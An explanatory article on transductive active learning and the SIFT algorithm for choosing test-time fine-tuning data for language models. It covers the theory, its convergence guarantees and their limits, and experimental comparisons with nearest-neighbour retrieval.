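# Transductive active learning and SIFT: the Krause group's work on fine-tuning language models at test time

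## Transductive active learning and the problem it solves

Transductive active learning is a way to choose a model's training data when one already knows what the model will have to predict. Jonas Hübotter, Andreas Krause and three colleagues at ETH Zurich set out its theory in 2024. It underlies SIFT, the algorithm in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) for fine-tuning a language model on examples picked for a single prompt.

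*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier installed on people's phones. Each user points the camera at their own surroundings, and the classifier would do better there after a little more training on similar images. The user's photos have no labels, so the extra training has to use a few labelled images from a large store collected elsewhere. The problem is how to choose those few images.

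Krause's group came to this question after years of work on safe exploration. Krause co-wrote SafeOpt (2015), an algorithm that tunes a machine by trial and error while avoiding settings that might be dangerous. Such an algorithm may test only settings that the evidence suggests are safe, but it has to gather information about other settings too. The 2024 theory extends this to the general problem of learning about one set of things when one can only observe another.

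### Relevant examples and diverse examples

Fine-tuning means continuing a trained model's training on a small dataset suited to a particular task. It takes far less compute than training from scratch. *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a companion to the main paper, notes that earlier research was mostly about the training procedure and less about how to obtain a good dataset.

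The obvious approach is nearest-neighbour retrieval, which picks the stored examples most similar to the target. A neural network turns each image or text into an embedding, a vector placed so that similar items lie close together. Retrieval measures an example's relevance by its cosine similarity to the target, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Retrieval scores each example separately, so if the store holds ten near-copies of the best match, it returns all ten, and the model learns little more from them than from one.

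In active learning, an algorithm chooses which inputs to observe, usually to learn a function everywhere. A popular version, uncertainty sampling, requests the label of the input for which the model's prediction is most uncertain. This tends to produce a varied dataset, but much of the variety may be irrelevant to the user's photos. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) made this criticism of BALD, a widely used rule that seeks information about a model's parameters, in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. BALD doesn't account for which inputs matter, so it tends to favour data of limited relevance.

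The remedy goes back to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who introduced transductive learning in 1982. He advised against solving a general problem as a step toward solving a specific one. By this reasoning, someone who needs predictions at ten known points should focus on those points rather than try to learn the whole function. On their conference poster, Hübotter and colleagues shorten this to "only learn what is needed to solve a task".

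Transductive active learning applies the advice to choosing data. The target space A contains the inputs whose values we want to predict, and the sample space S contains the inputs whose values we can observe. The task is to learn an unknown function f on A from noisy observations of f in S. Ordinary active learning is the case where A and S are both the whole domain. In the phone example, A is the user's photos, S is the labelled store, and the two do not overlap.

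### A belief over functions

To choose data by how much they would teach, one needs a measure of what is still unknown. Hübotter and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, it supplies an expected value and a variance for f at each input. It also supplies a covariance k(x, x′) for each pair of inputs, called the kernel, which encodes how much the value at one input reveals about the value at the other. After observations at a set of points X, with noise of variance ρ², the remaining variance at an input x is

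σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k_X(x)ᵀ (K_X + ρ²I)⁻¹ k_X(x)

The term k(x,x) is the variance before any observation. The vector k_X(x) lists the covariances between x and each observed point, the matrix K_X holds the covariances among the observed points, and I is the identity matrix. The expression after the minus sign is the uncertainty removed by the data. It is larger when the observed points correlate with x, and the inverse matrix discounts information that the observed points share.

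Suppose, for example, that the target and all candidates have a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. Observing one example with a correlation of 0.9 to the target reduces the target's variance from 1 to 0.26. Observing an exact copy of that example next, as nearest-neighbour retrieval would, reduces it only to 0.23. Observing instead an example that is less similar to the target, with a correlation of 0.6 to the target and 0.3 to the first example, reduces it to 0.14.

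The formula uses only the locations of the observations, not their values, so an algorithm can plan a whole batch before seeing any labels.

The method approximates the neural network's output as a linear function of the embedding, f(x) ≈ βᵀφ(x), because the network is not itself a Gaussian process. Here φ(x) is the embedding and β is a vector of unknown weights with a standard normal prior. This linear model is a Gaussian process whose kernel is the inner product of two embeddings, and under it the correlation between two predictions equals the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The method therefore uses the same similarities as retrieval, but also accounts for overlap between examples. The linear model only guides the choice of data. The network then trains on the chosen examples in the usual way, and guarantees about the linear model's variance do not automatically carry over to the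 network.

### Two selection rules

The general principle is to pick, at each step, the observation that leaves the least uncertainty about f on A. When there are many targets, their uncertainties can be combined in different ways, and the paper studies two.

Information-based transductive learning (ITL) chooses the point x in S that maximises the information gain I(f_A; y_x | D), where f_A stands for the values of f at the targets, y_x for the noisy observation at x, and D for the data so far. This gain is the expected drop in the entropy of f_A, which measures joint uncertainty about the targets. Variance-based transductive learning (VTL) chooses the x that minimises the sum of the targets' posterior variances, Σ_{x′∈A} Var[f(x′) | D, y_x].

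Unlike VTL, ITL takes account of dependence between targets. For example, nine of ten observable targets might sit close together and have nearly the same value, while the tenth is far away and slightly more uncertain than the others. VTL observes the cluster, because one observation there cuts the variance of nine targets at once. ITL observes the tenth target, because the other nine are so strongly correlated that their joint uncertainty is hardly more than that of one. Hübotter and colleagues use this case to distinguish ITL from a close relative of VTL. The better choice depends on whether one cares about average error or about knowing the whole set. With a single target, as in SIFT, the two rules coincide. If correlations are also non-negative, the first pick is the same as under cosine similarity, and the methods differ only from the second pick onwards.

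Neither rule was new in 2024. The physicist David MacKay proposed selecting data for what they reveal about chosen predictions in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He warned that all such criteria assume the model class is correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness". This warning is particularly relevant when a linear model is used in place of a neural network. Hübotter and colleagues also credit Seo, Wallat and colleagues (2000), in *Gaussian Process Regression*, and Yu, Bi and Tresp (2006), in *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design*. Yu and colleagues chose data to minimise the average predictive variance on test points known in advance, which is the idea behind VTL, although for simplicity they let the test points and the candidates be the same set. None of this earlier work proved that the rules converge when A and S are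 arbitrary sets, and that proof is the 2024 paper's contribution to the theory.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Even unlimited observations of points in S may not determine f on A. If a user photographs objects unlike any in the labelled store, some uncertainty will remain no matter which examples are selected. The irreducible uncertainty η_S²(x) is the variance f(x) would still have if we knew f exactly at every point of S. It is zero for targets inside S and usually positive for targets outside.

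The theorem also needs a measure of how much there is to learn. The information capacity γ_{A,S}(n) is the largest amount of information about f on A that any n observations in S could provide. Theorem 3.2 of Hübotter and colleagues then gives a constant C such that, if ITL or VTL selects the data, every target x in A satisfies, after n observations,

σ_n²(x) ≤ η_S²(x) + C · γ_{A,S}(n) / √n

The variance at a target is at most the part that no data from S could remove plus a part that more data can remove. When the capacity grows more slowly than √n, the removable part goes to zero at all targets, so the variance at each target approaches the lowest level that data from S allows. The theorem assumes that f comes from a Gaussian process with a known mean and kernel, that the noise is Gaussian with known variance, and that observations have diminishing returns (discussed below).

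The √n comes from bounding how much a group of about √n observations can still reveal about the target. Under diminishing returns, the gain from the best available observation shrinks from round to round. The gains cannot total more than the capacity γ, so after n rounds no single observation can add more than about γ/n. For a target outside S, Hübotter and colleagues show that some group of about √n sample points would reveal nearly everything that S as a whole can reveal about it. Each point adds at most γ/n, so the group adds at most √n times that, or γ/√n. The target's variance must therefore already be close to its floor. For a target inside S, no group is needed, and the bound improves to a constant times γ/n.

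The strength of this guarantee depends on the kernel. For the linear kernel on d-dimensional embeddings, capacity grows only like d·log n, so the removable part shrinks to zero as n grows. For the Laplace kernel, which describes very rough functions, the standard estimate of capacity grows faster than √n, so a cruder estimate is needed, proportional to the number of points in the domain.

In the proof, the constant scales with the number of points in S divided by the smallest eigenvalue of S's kernel matrix, and near-duplicates push that eigenvalue towards zero. With a linear kernel and more examples than embedding dimensions, the eigenvalue is exactly zero and the constant is infinite. An extension in the appendix fixes this by replacing S with a basis of at most d points. Even so, the theorem is much more useful for describing what the rules converge to than for predicting how well they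 do after fifty examples.

A smaller target space has a smaller capacity and therefore a tighter bound, which is the formal argument for targeted selection. But this argument compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that targeted selection always learns faster.

Theorem 3.3 drops the assumption that f is a random draw. For any fixed function that is smooth enough relative to the kernel, it bounds the actual prediction error with high probability by a multiple of the square roots of the same two parts.

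### When diminishing returns fail

Diminishing returns is formally called submodularity, which means that an observation adds no more value to a larger selection than to a smaller one contained in it. The assumption matters because both rules are greedy, meaning they select the best single observation, then the next best, without revising earlier choices. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard in their version of the problem, so some such shortcut is hard to avoid. Under submodularity, a classic result guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

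For ITL with a Gaussian process, submodularity provably holds when A contains all of S. But in that case ITL no longer directs sampling toward particular targets, and if the noise is the same everywhere, it reduces to uncertainty sampling. In the phone example, A and S do not overlap, so submodularity is an assumption and can be false.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate the failure with two coin flips and a target that records whether they differ. Observing one coin gives no information about the target, so a greedy rule assigns no value to observing either, even though observing both would determine the target.

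Something similar happens with Gaussian variables. Suppose a target embedding lies almost exactly halfway between two perpendicular examples, with a correlation of 0.7 to each. If observations are noise-free, one example provides 0.34 nats of information about the target (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the pair provides 1.96, nearly three times the sum of the separate amounts. Each example has a positive gain on its own here, but the greedy rule can still badly underrate the pair. For such cases the paper offers a weaker guarantee, which degrades as the synergy grows. In the Gaussian setting, an algorithm can also track whether the best available gain has started to rise as it runs.

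### Safe optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation, an older problem of the group's, fits the framework closely. The goal is to find the safe setting at which a machine performs best, without trying any unsafe setting along the way. Performance and safety are both unknown functions of the setting. The sample space S is the set of settings for which even a pessimistic estimate of safety meets the required threshold. The target space A is the set of possible optima, which are settings that might be safe and might also beat the best performance guaranteed so far. Both sets change after every trial.

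SafeOpt needs an upper limit on how fast the constraint can change from one setting to the next, which people rarely know in practice. It also enlarges the safe set in all directions, including ones that already look poor. When A is restricted to possible optima, ITL and VTL enlarge the safe set only where a better setting might lie. Hübotter and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best setting that any safe method could reach.

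They tested the rules on two synthetic problems and a simulated quadcopter. The quadcopter had to climb from one metre to two and hover there, without dropping below half a metre, while the algorithm tuned four control parameters to offset an unknown disturbance. Across the three problems, ITL and VTL matched or beat SafeOpt and the other baselines. On the quadcopter, they also converged faster than a version of SafeOpt that was given the true rate-of-change limit. Neither rule broke the height constraint in any of 25 random repetitions, whereas a standard method with no explicit safeguard broke it in 1.6 of its first 50 trials on average.

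This clean record is evidence that the method works in the quadcopter simulation, but it does not directly test the safety theorem. The proof relies on confidence intervals of a particular width, and the experiment used a width fixed by hand.

### Image classifiers

The experiments closest to the later language-model work used images. In each, the algorithm was given a small sample of unlabelled target images and repeatedly chose from 1,000 random candidates in a labelled training set. One task was to recognise the digits 3, 6 and 9 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small network that started from random weights. The other was to recognise ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. For this task, the researchers fine-tuned the last two layers of EfficientNet-B0, a network pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, on ten new images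 per round. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

ITL selected images from the target classes at more than twice the rate of cosine similarity. This is a little surprising, since cosine similarity selects only for relevance. One possible reason is that it averages similarity over all the targets, which may favour images that slightly resemble every target class. In the CIFAR-100 task, cosine similarity did better than random selection early on but fell behind it as its selections became redundant.

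After 100 rounds on CIFAR-100, ITL reached 87.5% accuracy on the target classes, compared with 82.5% for random selection and 83.2% for BADGE, an active learning method that favours diversity. When the researchers scored all candidates with ITL only once per round and took the top ten, without updating the scores after each pick, accuracy was 85.4%. So about three of the five points over random selection came from aiming at the targets, and the other two came from avoiding overlap within a batch. Many methods that ignore the targets did worse than random selection, probably because they kept choosing odd images from irrelevant classes.

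These tasks are small, and they suit the method because the labelled store contained many images from the target classes, so much of the job was to find them. But when the researchers removed 80% of those images, ITL's advantage grew. They also replaced the standard normal prior over the network's weights with a more refined estimate of the uncertainty about them, and saw no improvement on MNIST.

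Even the MNIST network learned faster with ITL than with randomly selected data, though its embeddings were initially meaningless. Hübotter and colleagues read the image results as a first indication that one could fine-tune a model separately for each query or prompt.

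## How SIFT chooses fine-tuning data for one prompt

Test-time fine-tuning adapts a language model to a single prompt before it answers. The system searches a large store of text for examples related to the prompt, trains a pre-trained model briefly on them, and answers with the adapted model. It then restores the original weights, so every prompt starts from the same model. SIFT, short for "Selects Informative data for Fine-Tuning", is a method for choosing the training examples.

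### From local learning to language models

Since the 1970s, statisticians have fitted separate regressions around each query point, giving nearby data more weight. In *Local Learning Algorithms* (1992), Bottou and Vapnik applied a similar idea to a neural network for reading handwritten digits. For each test image, they found the training images closest to it in pixel values and retrained only the network's last layer on those, because retraining the whole network for every image would have been too slow. Bottou recalls in *Locally Regularized Learning Systems* that the method beat all previous systems on a benchmark of postal digits, with an error rate of 3.3%, but was "quite slow". Three months later, Patrice Simard reached 2.5% with a different method.

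Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models. Their store was the training set of the Pile, a collection of 210 million text sequences that includes web pages, code and scientific papers. For each test text, their system retrieved up to 50 nearest neighbours and took one gradient step on each (several for long texts), a small change to the weights that makes the model predict that neighbour better. Because one step takes little compute, they could train the entire network rather than just its last layer. This reduced bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 20%, and most of the gain came from the first 20 neighbours.

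Hardt and Sun searched for neighbours using the same text that the model then had to predict, which might have leaked the answer into the selection. To check, they searched with the first half of each text and tested on the second half. Bits per byte fell to 83% of the original model's level, compared with 82% before, so leakage explains little of the gain.

They also found that training on the nearest neighbour first worked significantly better than training on it last. Krause's group later compared the two orders and found no difference. If the order doesn't matter, a system could save time by processing several examples at once.

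### Where retrieval goes wrong

The user has to wait for every gradient step, so a redundant example wastes their time. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* illustrates this with a prompt that asks for Michael Jordan's age and number of children. The store has four sentences: one gives his date of birth, one gives his age, and two give the number of children in different words. With two picks, nearest-neighbour retrieval chooses the age and the date of birth, which both answer the first half of the question. SIFT chooses the age and one of the sentences about children.

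Proposition K.1 in the paper proves this. Suppose embeddings have d dimensions, and the store contains unlimited copies of each basis vector e₁, e₂, …, e_d, each pointing along one dimension. The prompt points along (2, 1, 1, …, 1), scaled to length 1. Its nearest neighbour is e₁, and because the copies are unlimited, nearest-neighbour retrieval selects only e₁ and gains information only about the first dimension. In 10 dimensions, the prompt's squared length before scaling is 4 + 9 = 13, of which the first dimension contributes 4. However many examples retrieval selects, 9/13 of the variance, or about 69%, remains. SIFT also selects examples along the other dimensions, so its uncertainty goes to zero. With λ′ = 0.01 (explained below), ten SIFT picks reduce the variance to about 1%.

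This proof depends on exact duplicates. If the store held only one copy of each vector, retrieval would also collect all ten dimensions in ten picks, but with a hundred copies of each, all 50 picks would be e₁. The proposition shows that retrieval can fail completely, but how often it fails on real text depends on how repetitive the store is. Hübotter and colleagues argue that real data still resembles this extreme case, because the same information now appears in many places in different forms.

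Any method that gives each example a fixed score and takes the top ones has this problem, not just cosine similarity. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much training on an example would improve the prediction for the prompt. They use a more informative embedding, but two copies of an example still count as twice as helpful as one.

### The selection rule

SIFT is VTL with the prompt x* as its only target. At each step, it picks the example that leaves the least posterior variance at x*. A parameter called λ′ replaces the noise variance.

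There is no need to recompute the whole variance formula for each candidate. If k denotes the covariances that remain after the picks so far, observing x lowers the variance at the prompt by k(x*,x)² / (k(x,x) + λ′). The algorithm starts with the inner products of the embeddings as its covariances, and then repeats two operations:

1. Pick the example xₙ with the largest value of k(x*,x)² / (k(x,x) + λ′).
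2. Update every covariance, including those with the prompt: k(x,x′) ← k(x,x′) − k(x,xₙ) k(xₙ,x′) / (k(xₙ,xₙ) + λ′).

The second operation handles redundancy. Once SIFT has picked an example, near-copies of it have little remaining covariance with the prompt, so their scores drop sharply. Examples that have nothing in common with the pick keep their scores. The picked example stays in the pool, so SIFT can choose it again. If it does, the model takes another gradient step on the same text.

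Suppose all embeddings have length 1. Example a has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the prompt. Example b has a similarity of only 0.5, but is perpendicular to a, so the two share no information. The variance at the prompt starts at 1, and SIFT picks a first. What it picks next depends on λ′:

| λ′ | Variance after a | After a twice | After a and b | Second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.363 | 0.119 | b |
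| 1 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.555 | b |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.680 | 0.703 | a |

At λ′ = 0.01, picking *a* once provides nearly all the information *a* can give, so picking it again adds almost nothing. At λ′ = 2, each pick provides much less, and a second pick of *a*, the more relevant example, adds more than a first pick of *b*. SIFT still switches to *b* on the third pick, because each repeat of *a* adds less than the one before.

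In general, SIFT prefers a perpendicular example b to a repeat of a when

cos²(x*,b) > λ′/(2 + λ′) · cos²(x*,a)

In the example above, the switch happens at λ′ ≈ 1.28. At 0.01, the value in the paper's main experiments, SIFT picks b over repeating a if b's similarity to the prompt is more than about 7% of a's. The Michael Jordan example used a smaller value, 0.0001, which favours diversity even more. As λ′ grows without limit, SIFT approaches the worst form of retrieval, picking the nearest neighbour every time.

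The parameter λ′ can be understood as observation noise. If each observation is noisy, repeating the most relevant one helps. It can also be understood as the inverse of the training step size, since a model that learns little from each step may need several steps on the same text.

The rule squares the similarity, so an example whose embedding points in the same direction as the prompt's and one whose embedding points in the opposite direction count as equally informative. Ordinary retrieval would rank the opposite one last. This made no difference in the paper's experiments because the embedding model produced no negative similarities on the data.

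### From the linear model to the network

As in the image experiments, a linear model on fixed embeddings stands in for the network. The paper calls this a surrogate model. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Under the surrogate model, the correct logits are f*(x) = W*φ(x), where φ(x) is the embedding of x and W* is an unknown matrix of weights. Learning means moving from the pre-trained model's matrix, W_pre, towards W*.

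The surrogate learns by minimising its prediction loss L on the selected data plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖W − W_pre‖², for moving away from the pre-trained weights. In practice, the network takes gradient steps with no penalty. Proposition 3.3 connects these two procedures. The penalised solution satisfies W = W_pre − (1/λ)∇L(W), while a single gradient step with step size η gives W_pre − η∇L(W_pre). If λ = 1/η, the only difference is that the first uses the gradient at W and the second uses the gradient at W_pre, so the solutions are close when the gradient changes little between W_pre and W.

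This argument reasonably justifies one small step on the last layer. The actual procedure takes about 50 consecutive steps on all layers (or on small added weights for the larger models), using the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step. It also represents each text by a single embedding when selecting data, although the theory treats every next-token prediction as a separate observation. Hübotter and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that a few gradient steps should not change the network's internal representations much, which would keep the linear approximation roughly accurate.

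### How much the guarantees promise

Theorem 3.2 is the formal reason for minimising σₙ(x), the square root of the posterior variance. It bounds the total variation distance between the surrogate's predicted probabilities and the correct ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 for identical distributions and never more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every input x and every number of examples n, the distance is at most βₙ · σₙ(x), where

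βₙ = 2√(V(1 + 2B)) · [B + (L·V^{3/2}·d/λ) · log((2/δ)·√(1 + n/(dλ)))]

Here V is the vocabulary size, d is the embedding dimension, B is an upper limit on the distance between W_pre and W*, and L measures how strongly the probabilities can respond to the logits.

This bound is far too loose to be informative for a real language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so with B = 1, a modest correction to the pre-trained weights, the first term of βₙ alone is about 775. At λ′ = 0.01, 50 examples cannot reduce σₙ below about 0.014, even if each matches the prompt perfectly. The theorem therefore guarantees at best that the distance is below 11, but the distance is always at most 1. The second term is much larger, since it grows with V² once multiplied out. A huge λ would shrink it, but the theorem sets λ′ = λκ, where κ is another constant, so the data would then hardly reduce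 σₙ.

The constant κ is infinite as the paper defines it. It is the largest possible value of 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix A = diag(s) − ssᵀ, where s is the vector of token probabilities. Because these probabilities sum to 1, every row of A sums to 0, so its smallest eigenvalue is always 0.

The proof in Appendix K.6 takes its central bound from *UCB-based Algorithms for Multinomial Logistic Regression Bandits* (Amani and Thrampoulidis, 2021), which avoids this problem. That paper models a user's reaction to an advertisement and fixes the score of one outcome, "no click", at zero. Its matrix covers only the remaining outcomes, so the row sums and eigenvalues are positive. The SIFT paper applies the bound to all V tokens without fixing any of their scores.

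The natural fix is to set one token's logit to zero, which doesn't restrict the model because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. But this would change the other constants, and κ would still be at least 4(V − 1), or about 200,000. The learning rate for GPT-2 was 0.00005, which corresponds to λ = 20,000 under Proposition 3.3. Taken literally, the theory would then put λ′ in the billions, where SIFT would do little except select the nearest neighbour repeatedly. Adam loosens the link between λ and the learning rate, but it is hard to see how that could bring λ′ down to 0.01. In practice, λ′ is a tuning parameter whose value the theory doesn't determine.

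None of this stops the algorithm from working, because it uses only λ′ and never computes κ. The appendix also proves a version without V or κ, for numerical predictions with squared error. That version gives a cleaner reason to treat σₙ as a measure of error, but it doesn't cover token prediction.

The general convergence theorem for VTL also covers SIFT, with a rate of roughly 1/√n. But with 1,024-dimensional embeddings and λ′ = 0.01, the bound falls below the starting variance of 1 only after more than 20 million examples. In tests on the Pile, Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains shrank from pick to pick, which is consistent with the theorem's assumption of diminishing returns. However, the assumption covers all possible selections, not only the ones SIFT makes.

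In the linear model, the irreducible uncertainty is the squared length of the part of the prompt's embedding that no combination of stored embeddings can reproduce. A store with 1,024 linearly independent embeddings can reproduce any vector, so the irreducible uncertainty is zero for every prompt, including a question whose answer appears nowhere in the store. A low value means that the store covers the right directions in embedding space, but the store may still lack the needed facts. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) makes the related criticism that some earlier test-time training methods assume access to high-quality neighbours.

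### Running SIFT in practice

The embeddings come from a separate model, a version of RoBERTa with 355 million parameters that Hardt and Sun had trained on the Pile. Krause's group scaled every embedding to length 1. Their theory suggests that embeddings from the language model itself might work better. *Learning on the Job* (2025), which uses SIFT to choose tasks for reinforcement learning, takes its embeddings from the language model's last layer.

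The exact algorithm stores a covariance for every pair of candidates, which is impossible for 210 million texts. The researchers first retrieve the 200 nearest neighbours, then use SIFT to make 50 picks from them. Even with 1,000 candidates, selection adds less than 5% to the retrieval time on a single graphics card. They also wrote a version that avoids storing every covariance and recomputes only the most promising scores. It was slower on the Pile because the nearest candidates are all so similar to the prompt that it had to recompute nearly every score.

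Limiting SIFT to candidates from nearest-neighbour retrieval brings back some of the weakness that SIFT is meant to fix. In the store of Proposition K.1, the 200 nearest neighbours are all copies of e₁, so SIFT could choose only these copies and would fail exactly as retrieval does. Retrieving more candidates makes this less likely, and on the Pile the benefit levels off at about 1,000.

The low overhead applies only to selection. The gradient steps still take time, and *Reproducibility Report* (2025), an attempt to repeat Hardt and Sun's experiments, names training time as its main bottleneck. The group released a software library, activeft, which developers can use for selection in place of an existing nearest-neighbour search.

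## How much SIFT gains over nearest-neighbour retrieval

In the main experiment of *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, SIFT cut GPT-2's error in predicting text by 26.5%, while nearest-neighbour retrieval cut it by 21.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on related text, and SIFT's choice of examples made the reduction about a fifth larger. The experiments date from 2024, when GPT-2 was already five years old. Newer models have since overtaken the other models tested too, so the differences between selection methods matter more than the scores.

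### The experiment

Bits per byte measures a model's error on a text. It is the sum of −log₂ p over the text's tokens, divided by the text's length in bytes, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A model that gives a 1,000-byte text a total probability of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ scores 0.8. Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Most results below are percentages of the untuned model's bits per byte, so 100 means no change and lower is better.

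The test texts came from the Pile's test set. For each one, SIFT picked 50 examples from the Pile's training set with λ′ = 0.01, and the model took one gradient step on each example. Hübotter and colleagues used 1,812 test texts for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2-large (774 million), and a tenth as many for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

The Krause group fine-tuned Phi-3 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a d × d matrix and rank r, LoRA trains 2dr numbers instead of d². At the group's chosen rank of 64, the trained weights were slightly less than 1% of the model's total.

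The group compared SIFT with three other methods. Nearest-neighbour retrieval used each of the 50 nearest neighbours once. Uncertainty sampling chose a varied set from the 200 nearest neighbours, without regard to the prompt. The third method repeated the single nearest neighbour 50 times, to imitate a data store full of duplicates. The comparison was fair to retrieval because the group used a higher learning rate than Hardt and Sun and scaled the embeddings to length 1, and both changes improved retrieval's results.

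The system selects examples using the same text that the model must then predict, as in Hardt and Sun's experiments. Hardt and Sun checked for leakage with half-texts and found little under nearest-neighbour retrieval. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* reports no such check for SIFT, which could be more sensitive to leakage because it can train the model repeatedly on one closely matching text.

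### An uneven gain

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2-large | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 73.5 | 74.9 | 85.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | 78.3 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 80.2 | 82.6 | 92.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, 50 times | 133.3 | 153.3 | 256.6 |

SIFT did best on all three models. The standard errors for the two GPT-2 models are well under one point, so the advantage there is not due to chance. For Phi-3, they are 1.1 points for retrieval and 2.0 for SIFT, so the size of the gain is much less certain.

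Hübotter and colleagues suggest that SIFT's advantage over retrieval grows with the strength of the model. Across their three models, it rises from 4.8 to 5.7 to 5.9 percentage points. But as a share of retrieval's score it is 6.1%, 7.1% and 6.4%, which shows little trend. Repeating one example did more harm with each stronger model, which would fit their view that larger models learn faster at test time and so need more varied data. Phi-3 isn't directly comparable with the other models, though, because they trained it with LoRA and a learning rate ten times as high.

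SIFT's gains vary widely across the Pile's component datasets. With GPT-2, SIFT reached 53.8 on NIH Grants (abstracts of medical research grants), compared with 84.9 for retrieval. On US patents it reached 62.9 against 80.3, and on GitHub code 30.0 against 42.1. It gained nothing on FreeLaw, a collection of court opinions, or on DeepMind Math, a set of school-level problems. Across the 13 datasets with at least ten test texts, the median gain over the strongest competitor was only 2.8 points.

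The Phi-3 result depends even more on one dataset. On GitHub, SIFT scored 46.5 and retrieval scored 80.8. GitHub is about a tenth of the Pile by size, and if its share of the test texts is similar, this gap accounts for about 3.5 of the 5.9 points. The large gain on NIH Grants nearly disappeared, with 98.6 for SIFT and 100.1 for retrieval. The individual Phi-3 figures are rough because there were only about 180 test texts in total, and some datasets probably contributed just a few.

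### Repetition or diversity

Unlike nearest-neighbour retrieval, SIFT avoids redundant examples and can pick the same example several times. The evidence suggests that this repetition produced most of the large gains.

In one experiment, Hübotter and colleagues gave SIFT only the 50 nearest neighbours to choose from. Retrieval trains on those same 50 texts, so SIFT could only drop some and repeat others. It still did better than retrieval, and giving it more candidates improved the result further.

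SIFT repeats examples even at λ′ = 0.01, where it would be expected to strongly favour new ones, because the nearest neighbours of a prompt usually resemble one another. Suppose example a has a similarity of 0.98 to the prompt, and example b has a similarity of 0.90 to both the prompt and a. After SIFT picks a, picking a again reduces the variance by 0.0047, while picking b reduces it by 0.0034. SIFT therefore repeats a, because b is less similar to the prompt and adds little information beyond a. At λ′ = 0.0001, it would pick b.

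The group's tests of different λ′ values on GPT-2 also help to separate the two effects:

| λ′ | All datasets | NIH Grants | US patents | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 112.9 | 123.9 | 119.9 | 54.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 78.5 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 41.4 |
| 0.0001 | 76.7 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 35.9 |
| 0.01 | 73.5 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 30.0 |
| 0.1 | 73.2 | 52.9 | 62.2 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 74.9 | 54.2 | 63.2 | 29.2 |
| 100 | 85.6 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 36.1 |
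| 10,000 | 129.8 | 93.5 | 105.4 | 51.3 |
| Retrieval | 78.3 | 84.9 | 80.3 | 42.1 |

When λ′ is 10⁻⁸, SIFT's criterion gives repeats almost no value, so it selects for diversity, and its overall score is no better than retrieval's. When λ′ is 10, SIFT repeats examples much more readily but keeps most of its advantage over retrieval, including nearly all of it on NIH Grants, patents and GitHub. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because a very small λ′ also leads SIFT to select less relevant examples. Diversity does seem to matter somewhat, since the best overall score comes when λ′ is 0.1 rather than 10.

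SIFT fails at both extremes. At 10,000 it trains on little besides the nearest neighbour, and the model overfits. The failure at 10⁻¹² is more likely due to rounding error than to too much diversity. Single-precision arithmetic can't distinguish 1 from 1 + 10⁻¹², so after the first pick the algorithm may be comparing numerical noise. Diversity alone should not be so harmful, since uncertainty sampling also picks varied examples from the same 200 candidates and scored 80.2.

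SIFT matched or beat retrieval on every dataset, within the margin of error, for λ′ between 10⁻⁸ and 10, so users don't need to tune λ′ precisely. Hübotter and colleagues also report that SIFT beats all its competitors on every dataset with the best λ′ for each. That comparison is biased in SIFT's favour, because the best λ′ is chosen using the test results.

Training on the same text several times may help because the Pile's training set contains near-copies of many test texts. In one example from the appendix, the prompt is a computer-generated PHP file describing a metadata tag, and SIFT's first pick is a file from the same project that differs only in the name of the tag. A model that memorises this file can predict nearly all of the test text. Repeating the nearest neighbour 50 times raised GPT-2's error by a third overall but cut it almost in half on GitHub, which is also consistent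 with this hypothesis.

The appendix also has a counterexample. For a ruling in a vaccine-injury case, SIFT's first pick was a later decision in the same case with nearly the same opening, yet SIFT gained nothing on court opinions overall. The embedding covers only the start of a long text, and perhaps near-copies of court opinions match only there.

One could check the hypothesis by measuring how much each test text overlaps with its nearest neighbour, or by removing near-copies from the store and running SIFT again. The result would affect how to interpret the group's finding that SIFT's advantage grew as they enlarged the store from 3% to 33% to 100% of the Pile. The group suspects that repetition explains the first increase and diversity explains the second. But a larger store is more likely to contain a near-copy of any given text, so repetition might explain both.

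### An outside test

*Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching* (Khamis and Maalouf, 2026) compares SIFT with nearest-neighbour retrieval and the paper's own method, HullFT. HullFT approximates the prompt's embedding as a weighted average of a few stored examples, then repeats each example roughly in proportion to its weight. The tests used GPT-2, 150 test texts from each of 12 Pile datasets, and the same embedding model as the original SIFT study.

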